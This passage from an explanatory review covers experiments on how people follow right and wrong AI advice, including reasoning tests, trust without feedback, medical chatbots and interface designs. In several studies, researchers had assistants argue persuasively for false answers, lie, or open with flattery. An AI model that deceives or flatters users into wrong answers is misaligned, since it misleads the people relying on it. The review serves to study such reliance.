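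Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. This pattern, which statisticians call an *interaction*, did not appear in any of the three experiments. In the fourth experiment, for example, payment raised declining by 8.9 percentage points without AI and by 6.2 points with it, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

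The estimates are too imprecise to show that AI leaves the effect of payment intact, and AI could have halved it. The comparison also depends on the measure, since in relative terms payment had a larger effect on people with AI. Their declining rate in the fourth experiment rose from 1.7% to 7.8%, more than fourfold, while the rate without AI rose by less than a third. Even so, people with AI still declined far less often than people without it, whether or not payment was offered.

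### A reasoning test with right and wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people both right and wrong advice to see whether they could tell the two apart. This can't be tested with an adviser that is almost always wrong. They use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They also propose that AI now works as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation, but their experiments are informative even if one rejects that theory.

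Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

Some participants worked alone. The others could open a chat with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions for each question to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, each with a short explanation. Nobody had to open the chat or follow its answers.

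In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who opened the chat followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Later experiments added a time limit, or payment combined with feedback.

| Condition | Right advice followed (*a*) | Wrong advice followed (*b*) | *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
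| Second, 30 seconds a question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

The 79.8% covers only the questions on which people chose to open the chat. They opened it on about 53% of the questions the AI got wrong, so they adopted its wrong answer on about 42% of them. Their accuracy on all the questions the AI got wrong was 31.5%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone, a difference of about 14 points. So roughly a third of the wrong answers people adopted replaced right ones. The rest would probably have been wrong anyway, because the AI's errors were the same ones people make by themselves.

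When the AI was right, people's accuracy was 71.0%. Overall, people with the AI scored about 51%, slightly better than people without it, even though half of the advice was wrong. At these scores, an assistant helps on average if it is right more than about 36% of the time. The film model was right far less often than that. People's confidence rose more than their accuracy did, from 65.3% to 77.0%.

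Across all of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they saw, replaced 19.7% with the right answer and replaced 7.1% with a different wrong one. So in about a quarter of the cases where people overruled wrong advice, they still gave a wrong answer. The simple formula for final accuracy does not account for this.

### Time limits, payment and feedback

A 30-second limit lowered the scores of people working without AI from 47% to 33%. People who often used the AI also scored eight or nine points lower under the limit, whether its advice was right or wrong. The negative value in the table suggests that hurried people followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, but this could be due to chance.

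Unlike the pathologists, these participants did not turn to the AI more when they were in a hurry. They opened the chat on 50% of questions with the 30-second limit and 54% without it. This may be because the pathologists already had the AI's estimate on the screen, whereas these participants had to use some of their 30 seconds to ask the chatbot.

Payment combined with feedback had a much larger effect. Participants earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and they learned after every question whether they had been right. They overruled 42.3% of wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, which is better than if they had relied less on all advice.

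The experiment can't show how much of this came from the money. People also learned from the feedback that the AI was often wrong, which is useful to know however much they were paid, and the film quiz suggests that small payments alone have much less effect.

Payment and feedback also improved people's own reasoning. On the one question that each participant answered without AI, accuracy rose from 42% in the control group to 64% in the group with payment and feedback. With wrong advice, it rose from 31% to 46%. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the control group and about 19 points in the other group, although these estimates are rough. People with payment and feedback were better at rejecting bad advice, but more of them would have answered correctly without it.

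### When it pays to think for oneself

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that a perfectly rational person who knows how accurate the AI is will still follow it too often, because working out an answer takes effort. In their model, such a person follows the AI whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort cost ÷ (reward + penalty)

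Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one costs 10 cents, and the effort of working it out feels as bad as losing 3 cents. The last term is 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15. The person will follow the AI unless she expects her accuracy to exceed the AI's by more than 15 percentage points. If the reward and penalty were a dollar each, the margin would be 1.5 points. The model therefore predicts that higher stakes reduce overreliance.

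This explanation fits the reasoning test, where a few more seconds of thought can produce the right answer, but it fits the film quiz less well. People can't work out the colour of a turtle they have never seen. Declining to answer also took less effort than asking the AI, so people who were only saving effort would have left more blanks. The rise in confidence is a better explanation for the quiz, although Marcoccia and colleagues did not establish what caused the rise.

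Holstein and colleagues tested two ways of paying people for effort. Their 180 participants labelled distorted images while seeing an AI's suggestion. Under ordinary pay, people accepted the suggestion without trying the task on 51% of images. A bonus for every image that people solved themselves cut this to 13%. But participants often clicked the button to solve the image and then entered the AI's answer, and some wrote that they had done it for the bonus. The second scheme paid a bonus only where the AI's confidence was low. It raised accuracy from 50% to 57% on images that people usually judge better than the AI, but it also made them accept fewer suggestions on images where the AI was better.

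Overall accuracy was 64.3% under ordinary pay, 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with groups of 60 people, chance could easily produce differences that small. The fall in accepted suggestions is far too large to be due to chance.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus for accuracy did not significantly raise human raters' overall accuracy or reduce their overreliance on AI assistance. An organisation therefore can't assume that making people care more about the answer will make them better at judging the advice.

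### Who follows wrong advice

In Shaw and Nave's combined data, people who said they trusted AI gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice. Whether the AI was right made less difference for people who did well on a two-minute reasoning test and, to a smaller extent, for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

In Vinas and colleagues' experiment, doctors' attitudes towards AI did not predict how far they followed meaningless labels, so a trust questionnaire may predict reliance in some settings but not others. Shaw and Nave's participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the test, so some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it. If so, the questionnaire would predict reliance less well if people completed it beforehand.

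### The warning that the next person doesn't get

Declining to answer also gives information to whoever uses the response next. Suppose a nurse can't find out what dose of a drug a new patient takes and writes "unknown". The pharmacist who reads the chart knows to call the patient's doctor. If the nurse instead enters a plausible dose that an AI assistant suggested, the pharmacist sees an ordinary entry and has no reason to call.

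Suppose office workers fill in records correctly, incorrectly or not at all at the same rates as the unpaid groups who took the film quiz in the fourth experiment. A specialist correctly completes every record they leave blank, and nobody checks the others. Without AI, the workers get 28% of the records right and the specialist adds another 32%, so about 60% end up right. With AI, the workers get about 10% right and the specialist adds only 2%, so about 12% end up right. The AI lowers the workers' share of correct records by 17 percentage points, but it lowers the final share by 47 points because the specialist no longer sees most of the hard cases.

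The office could ask people how confident they are and send the answers they doubt to the specialist. This would work only if people felt less sure when the AI had misled them. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, average confidence was about the same whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. People were somewhat more likely to be right when they felt surer, but their confidence would have been a poor way to find the AI's errors.

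### The same quiz with a better model

These results depend on how often the AI is wrong. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put their six questions to three newer models. Judging by the answers they print, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three. Deferring to the AI lowered scores in the experiments, but someone who copied GPT-5.5 on every question would score 83%, compared with 28% for people working alone and 60% for the imaginary office with its specialist.

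No one has tested whether a model that is usually right would reduce how often people decline to answer by as much. The reduction might be even larger, since people would have better reason to trust the model. That would matter little for film trivia, but an organisation may care more about a few serious errors than about its average score, and it would then have no blank answers or notes of doubt to warn it of those errors. The experiments also used payments of a few cents, so they can't show how people would behave if a wrong answer could harm a patient or get them fired.

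The only question that all three newer models got wrong was which vehicle the character Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. GPT-5.5 answered that it was a scooter, Gemini that she has no car of her own, and Claude that it was a Toyota Auris. The correct answer is a Toyota Aygo. Each answer was plausible on its own, but anyone who asked all three models would have seen that at least two had to be wrong.

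## People who consult the same assistant repeatedly

The film quiz ended after six questions, and participants did not learn which of their answers were wrong. Someone who uses the same assistant every day has more chances to discover that it is unreliable. If experience corrects misplaced trust, people will follow a bad assistant's wrong advice less often the longer they use it, and one-off experiments exaggerate the danger.

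In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. People first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and asked on which day it was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting. People got only about half of the 30 questions right.

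Each person then discussed five of the questions with an assistant and answered them again. The assistant was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and its instructions specified which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some groups saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

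| Experiment | Correct answers shown | Switched: assistant had always been right | Switched: right half the time | Switched: always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The first two experiments ended with a question the participant was unsure about, and the assistant's last answer was right about half the time. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people would have switched by chance, so the 61% is less alarming than it looks. The third experiment ended with the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant's last answer was always wrong. Chance would explain only about 3% of switches in that experiment. The third experiment's switch rates are follow rates for wrong advice (*b*), measured on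 people who already had the right answer.

The assistant's record mattered a great deal when people saw the correct answers, but made no detectable difference when they didn't. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the bad assistant. The third experiment assigned feedback at random, which rules out the explanation that the first two experiments differed because they recruited different kinds of students.

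In Shaw and Nave's reasoning test, payment and feedback together made people reject more wrong advice. Jones and colleagues' results help to interpret this finding, because feedback changed whom people trusted even without payment for correct answers.

### A good record makes the next error more persuasive

Feedback did not always reduce overreliance. The reliable assistant's first wrong answer persuaded 67% of people who had received feedback, compared with 38% of those who had not. With about 50 people in each group, a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. People had learned which assistant to trust, but that did not help them spot its first wrong answer.

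This matters when predicting the effect of a better model. Suppose a developer cuts a model's errors from 10 in every 100 answers to 5, and users who notice the improvement start following 67% of its wrong answers instead of 38%. The number of wrong answers they follow would fall from 3.8 per hundred answers to about 3.4. A forecaster who assumed that *b* stayed at 38% would expect it to fall to 1.9. The better model would still be worth having, since users would probably accept more of its right answers too.

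### Why trust stays where it started

A simple model of learning shows why feedback matters so much. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, used a standard formula for how a rational person would estimate an AI's accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (*S* × starting estimate + successes seen) ÷ (*S* + successes seen + failures seen)

*S* measures how firmly the person holds the starting estimate, expressed as a number of imagined past outcomes. If someone starts at 80% with *S* = 10, four confirmed successes raise her estimate to 12 ÷ 14, or 86%, while four confirmed failures lower it to 8 ÷ 14, or 57%. If she never learns whether the answers were right, both counts stay at zero and her estimate stays at 80%, however accurate the assistant is.

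The formula also explains why trust may seem to fall more easily than it rises. Four successes raise her estimate by 6 points, while four failures lower it by 23. Trust probably does grow a little with a good record, although Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and "is lost rather than gained". In their fourth experiment, a reliable AI's success at persuading people rose only slightly, from 83% in the first conversation to 90% at the end. But the AI mostly argued for true answers in the first conversations, and argued equally often for true and false ones in the last. In a fairer comparison that Jones and colleagues also report, a good record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%.

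In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 participants used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and learned after each of 30 trials whether it had been right. Their estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under the formula. At that rate, the person in the example would still put the assistant's accuracy at about 69% after four failures in a row.

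*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses the same data and finds that the average combines two different responses. In 67.3% of trials, people did not change their reported estimate at all. When they did change it, they moved it nearly as far as the formula prescribes. People may still have taken in the feedback when they left their estimate unchanged. One more success would take the person in the example from 80% to just under 82%, and few people would bother to move a slider for that. Consistent with this, reports were more likely to change after more surprising outcomes.

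Biswas and colleagues also found that people carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next, although its accuracy differed between tasks. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. A person who can check an assistant's grammar and finds it good may therefore trust its travel advice partly for that reason.

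People can learn much faster. In Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right, using only the confidence score it displayed, and saw the result after every judgment. One group saw scores that were systematically too high. They accepted 62% of the wrong answers in the first ten trials. In the last ten, they accepted only 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. Unlike Jones's participants, these people learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. But they had prompt feedback on all 50 judgments, and the score separated right from wrong answers unusually well. Even with such feedback, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong.

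### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People without feedback can still use how often an adviser agrees with them as a clue to its quality. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers of differing quality. They distinguished better advisers from worse ones whether or not they received feedback.

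If *h* is the share of questions that the person gets right alone, *p* is the adviser's accuracy, and their errors are unrelated, then on questions with two options

agreement rate = *hp* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)

The first term covers cases in which both are right, and the second covers cases in which both are wrong. Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 66% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. The 30-point difference in accuracy shows up as a 12-point difference in agreement. On questions where the person is right 95% of the time, the difference in agreement is 27 points. It therefore makes sense to pay most attention to agreement when one feels sure, provided that one is more often right when one feels sure.

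For someone who is right half the time, the formula gives 50% agreement with every adviser. Jones and colleagues designed their experiments this way. The first four conversations covered two questions that the participant had answered confidently and correctly and two answered confidently but wrongly, so the perfect assistant and the useless one each agreed with the participant exactly twice. The experiments therefore show what happens when people get no feedback and can't judge an assistant by how often it agrees with them. People who know their subject may do better.

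Judging an adviser by how often it agrees with you can also mislead, because you will overrate one that shares your mistakes and underrate one that would correct them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) showed that people judge AI this way. Participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Without feedback, they relied more on a model that had agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. Once they were told how accurate the model had been overall, that figure affected their reliance more than earlier agreement did. So an organisation may not need to show people the right answer in every case if it can measure the model's accuracy and tell them the result.

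Jones's participants noticed some falsehoods on their own. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted 83% of the reliable assistant's answers and 53% of the unreliable one's. Yet in the fifth conversation they followed both equally. Perhaps they felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

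### Decisions that provide little feedback

Jones and colleagues, and Lu and Yin, name many kinds of decisions that rarely provide the prompt, clear feedback that these experiments did. Bail and child welfare decisions rarely provide it either.

| Problem with the feedback | Examples |
|---|---|
| It comes late | Long-term investments, diet, career choices, matchmaking |
| Other causes also affect the outcome | Job applications, business decisions |
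| It never comes | Disputed questions of history or politics, advice about relationships |
| It comes only for some choices | College admissions, bail, child-welfare reports |

Feedback on only some choices can be worse than none, because it can make a poor model look good. Suppose a college admits the 200 of its 1,000 applicants whom a model recommends, and 180 of them do well. The model then appears to be right 90% of the time. But if 300 of the rejected applicants would also have done well, the model was right about only 680 of the 1,000, or 68%. The college can't find this out unless it admits some applicants the model advised against.

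In other cases the feedback exists but people have to look for it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right half the time. Participants could check its answers anywhere online, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the particular answer. People who start out trusting a chatbot too much may therefore find the least evidence against it, and their trust could last for that reason alone.

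Having the feedback is no guarantee either, as the doctors showed who saw every patient's outcome and still believed in a useless drug.

### AI advisers and human ones

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone who received advice also saw the correct answers. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. Both figures include conversations where the adviser supported the person's existing answer. In first conversations where the adviser and the person disagreed, 83% of people adopted the AI's answer and 50% adopted the human adviser's.

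The human advisers were ordinary people recruited online, not experts, and about half the time they had to argue against the answer they had chosen themselves. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that helium lets a balloon defy gravity. The result is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would compare with a physics teacher.

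The AI's longer and better-informed arguments are a more likely explanation for its influence than a preference for machines. The instructions mentioned only "an advisor". Nearly everyone who talked to the AI recognised it, but about half of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to an AI. They were about as easy to persuade as those who thought they were talking to a human (51% and 47%).

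A good record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' view that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake. Jones and colleagues also suggest that human advisers got little credit for right answers because they often explained even those badly.

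Many professionals now advise clients with an AI's help. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) studied this arrangement in experiments and found that seeing the adviser make an error affected trust more than how the AI stepped in did.

Conversation also made advice more persuasive. In the third experiment, some people got only a one-line hint that named the supposedly correct answer. In the last round, hints persuaded 17% of people and conversations persuaded 42%. With feedback, a good record made hints more persuasive too (25% against 6%), apparently because people learned whether the source was worth following. Flattery in the AI's opening message predicted successful persuasion, but flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have been the cause.

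### When the truth had an advantage

Even without feedback, people could resist bad advice if false claims were harder to defend. To test this, Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which people could not tell from the AI's record whether its current answer was true. These were the first conversations of all four experiments and the last conversations of all but the third, where the AI's last answer was always false. When the AI disagreed with people, it persuaded 81% of them if its answer was true and 71% if it was false.

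The advantage grew with people's prior confidence, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 at 90%. It came mostly from people who were confident and right, because they were harder to talk out of their answer. Hints showed no such advantage, so people seem to need to hear an argument before they can find its flaw. Human advisers had more trouble than the AI persuading people of falsehoods. In the last conversation of the fourth experiment, they persuaded 65% of people when arguing for true answers and only 33% when arguing for false ones.

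Some of the AI's difficulty came from conceding the argument. GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of conversations when it had to argue that the sourdough starter was half-size on day 5. The models would also usually have given the true answer anyway, and they may be better at defending their own answers. If so, the advantage of arguing for the truth would disappear on questions that a model gets wrong by itself.

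Confidence in one's own answer gives limited protection. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those high-confidence answers were wrong. People also mostly ask an assistant about things they are unsure of.

### How far five conversations can stand for real use

The finding that people learn nothing without feedback comes only from experiments on psychology students at one American university. The fourth experiment recruited a broader group of adults, who did learn from feedback, but it had no comparison group without feedback. The students had no money at stake and may have cared little about billiard balls and sourdough.

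The assistant was also told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to lie. An assistant that makes a mistake by accident might defend it less skilfully or admit to being unsure, which would make the mistake easier to catch. On the other hand, participants were warned that the assistant might be wrong, and chatbot users can easily forget such warnings.

No real assistant is wrong every time, and smaller differences in accuracy are harder to learn, even with perfect feedback. If one assistant is right 90% of the time and another is right 80% of the time, the better one makes one error on average over ten checked answers. About 38% of the people who check ten answers from the worse one will also see no more than one error, so they will have no reason to trust it less.

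In practice, people use the same assistant for months. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI more over time, even though they recognised its imperfections. Their trust depended on its consistency and transparency as well as its performance. An assistant can be consistent and still be wrong, so trust based partly on consistency could grow without any evidence that the advice is good.

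## Users who receive partly right advice

In most experiments so far, each piece of advice was either right or wrong. But chatbots often answer in several paragraphs, and some may be right and others wrong. Someone who asks about a sudden, severe headache might get a sound explanation of migraine and the correct dose of a painkiller, but no warning that such a headache can be an emergency.

### Why a mixed answer is hard to judge

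Long answers are often only partly right, even when the model is very accurate. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. About 60% of such answers will be entirely right (0.95^10). The other 40% will contain at least one error, and most of those will contain exactly one.

Suppose a reader checks three of the ten claims at random. If the answer contains one error, she has a 70% chance of missing it. Confirming three claims would then give her a fair reason to think better of the model, but it wouldn't help her find the false claim among the other seven. People probably check whatever is easiest to look up. Language models are likely to be most reliable on well-documented facts, so the claims people check may be more accurate than the ones they take on trust.

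A reader who suspects that an answer is entirely wrong can ignore it, but if only one part is wrong, she has to work out which part. The wording gives her little help, because language models write true and false claims in the same fluent style, and training can reward them for sounding convincing.

Omissions are especially hard to find. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one example each of a model's reasoning about whether something in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted a single error in some examples and left the others intact. They asked each person whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

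| Change to the reasoning | Share of people who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A necessary step left out | 39.4% |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% |
| An invented detail added | 66.3% |

Some people report errors even in sound reasoning, so fewer than 39.4% probably noticed the missing step. The question's wording may have contributed, since a missing step is not obviously a "factual or logical error". But omissions were also the most common fault Park and colleagues found in the unaltered reasoning of six models. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study in which AI drafts of clinical notes often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted.

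Mixed answers also make reliance harder to measure. The follow rates *a* and *b* are the shares of right and wrong advice that users follow, but an answer with nine true claims and one false claim is neither entirely right nor entirely wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* gives the example of a user who agrees with a model's argument for an option but doesn't choose it. It is unclear whether that user relied on the model. The paper proposes measuring which parts of an answer people accept, or how much of its text they keep in their own work.

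With that approach, *a* becomes the share of right parts that people keep, and *b* the share of wrong parts that they keep. This works if the parts can be judged separately, but less well if they can't, as when an answer recommends two medicines that are each safe alone but dangerous together.

### Chatbots as medical advisers to the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. In 2024, they gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten invented scenarios, written as if the reader were the patient. The conditions ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and each scenario included irrelevant details.

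Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions without knowing what the scenario's writers had in mind.

Three groups had to consult a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions.

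| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | at most about 48% | no detectable difference from people using the models |

(The 48% follows from the published result that the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.)

The control group did better at naming conditions than the people who used a chatbot, even though the chatbot could nearly always name one. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

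The models were much worse at choosing a course of action. Someone who always copied their choices would still have been wrong 44% of the time, so the models' errors partly explain the users' poor results on this question.

The 94.9% may also exaggerate the models' advantage at naming conditions. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a longer answer had more chances to be right. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone may well have named more. The comparison with the control group is fairer, since all participants answered the same way.

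### Where the right answer went missing

To find out where the information was lost, Bean and colleagues looked for relevant conditions in what the models wrote to users.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the rate fell by about 26 points when a person described the symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to suggest.

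*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this problem the "preformulation gap". Medical benchmarks start with a case that someone has already organized, but patients must describe their own symptoms without knowing which ones matter. Other people can also influence the description. The paper cites a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, in which researchers added relatives or friends who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this shifted the recommendations considerably, mostly towards less urgent care.

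Information was also lost after the chatbot made its suggestions. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of users' answers contained one. Even if every right answer had come from the chatbot, about half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition would have ended in an answer without one.

The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were right. Users therefore chose only slightly better than someone picking suggestions at random, who would have been right about 34% of the time.

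A list of possible conditions may not help a person choose between them. If a headache could come from tension or from bleeding around the brain, the patient needs to know which symptoms would distinguish the two. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots for patients, similarly notes that when a long answer mixes self-care, emergency warnings and further questions, a reader without medical training can't easily tell what to do now.

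Users also had some reason to doubt the chatbots. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, a chatbot gave a correct answer and then added wrong suggestions after the user supplied more details. Some users steered the conversation away from mistakes, and one seems to have held back information to test whether the chatbot's suggestions fitted it.

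### Whether a newer model or a simulated patient would help

All three models date from 2024, but they could already identify a relevant condition almost every time, so the greater medical knowledge of newer models could add little by itself. A newer model could still help by prompting users for missing symptoms or explaining which suggestion fits best. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

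*CARE-Bench* cites the finding that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. These results come from written scenarios, so they measure the advice but not what patients do with it. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers set up such tests affects how often models seem to fail.

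GPT-4o did not behave like real people when Bean and colleagues had it play the patient, as developers might do to avoid the expense of testing on people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their choices were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either in all ten attempts or in none. Simulated patients and real people also named the right conditions in different scenarios.

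Models' scores on exam questions were also a poor guide to how well their users did. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario.

The trial is an imperfect guide to what real patients would do. None of the participants was ill, and someone in pain might describe symptoms more carefully or more confusedly. Participants also worked from a written description. Real patients may experience their symptoms more vividly, but they don't have a list of them to consult.

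### When the assistant asks questions first

An assistant could get more complete descriptions by asking questions before it gives advice. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such questions affect the way people check the advice.

In the study, 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement. The assistant presented a plan for each decision, with one paragraph for each part. For half of the participants, it first asked about their preferences on two of the three parts. One of the three plans each person saw met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one.

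In one task, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the participant wanted to install it or have someone else do it. A faulty plan matched the participant's answer but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the error by comparing the plan with the list of requirements beside it.

They could accept a plan unchanged or select paragraphs that they wanted the assistant to change.

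| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty paragraphs kept | 57% | 66% |
| Errors named in a request for changes | 38% | 30% |

(The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance.)

Questions raised people's acceptance of correct plans by 15 percentage points and of faulty plans by 13 percentage points. They didn't make people noticeably better at telling the two apart. Participants may also have asked for changes to correct plans because they wanted something different, so the acceptance rate for correct plans isn't a pure measure of *a*.

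The second and third rows show why a yes-or-no measure of whether people reject wrong advice is misleading. Without questions, people asked for changes to 61% of the faulty plans, but in about three out of ten of those cases, they left the faulty paragraph alone and asked to change something else.

The location of the error mattered too.

| Where the error was | Faulty paragraph kept | Error named |
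|---|---|---|
| In a part the assistant had asked about | 72% | 23% |
| In a part it had not asked about | 59% | 37% |
| No questions asked | 57% | 38% |

The last two rows are almost the same, so people seem to have accepted more faulty paragraphs only in the parts the assistant had asked about, perhaps because they felt they had already dealt with those parts. People who had answered questions read each plan for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 for the others, and felt less need to double-check it. Their trust in the assistant was not measurably higher.

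The paragraphs that followed a question also matched the participant's own preference, while the assistant chose an option at random for the part it hadn't asked about. Participants may have inspected that part more closely because they liked it less. Zheng and colleagues can't separate this explanation from the effect of answering a question.

At the end, the researchers explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People who said they had noticed the specific problem had kept the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who said they had only suspected a problem and 92% for those who had noticed nothing. Some people may have claimed a suspicion they never had, which would make suspicion look less useful than it is. Still, a general warning that AI makes mistakes may do little good if it only makes people suspicious.

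These errors were also relatively easy to find. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found an error of this kind, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the plan's sources. The main experiment therefore left out factual errors.

Questions may still be worth asking, because the answers may prevent errors. The experiment fixed the number of faulty plans, so it couldn't measure that benefit. At the acceptance rates above, questions would have to reduce the share of faulty plans by a quarter to keep people from accepting more faulty plans than they would without questions. That reduction seems quite possible for a chatbot that often lacks half of a patient's symptoms.

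### Advice broken into its components

An interface can also show users the separate judgments behind an overall recommendation, so they can see where it might be weak. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each advertisement three times, using the photographs alone, the technical details alone, and both together. All participants saw the overall verdict, and half also saw the two separate verdicts.

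The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, both when the separate verdicts agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement therefore gave no information about whether the advice was right.

| Cars and display | Right advice followed (*a*) | Wrong advice followed (*b*) | *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cars, overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 11.7 points |
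| All cars, separate verdicts shown | 74.7% | 64.2% | 10.5 points |
| Verdicts agreed but hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% | 8.3 points |
| Verdicts agreed and shown | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 points |
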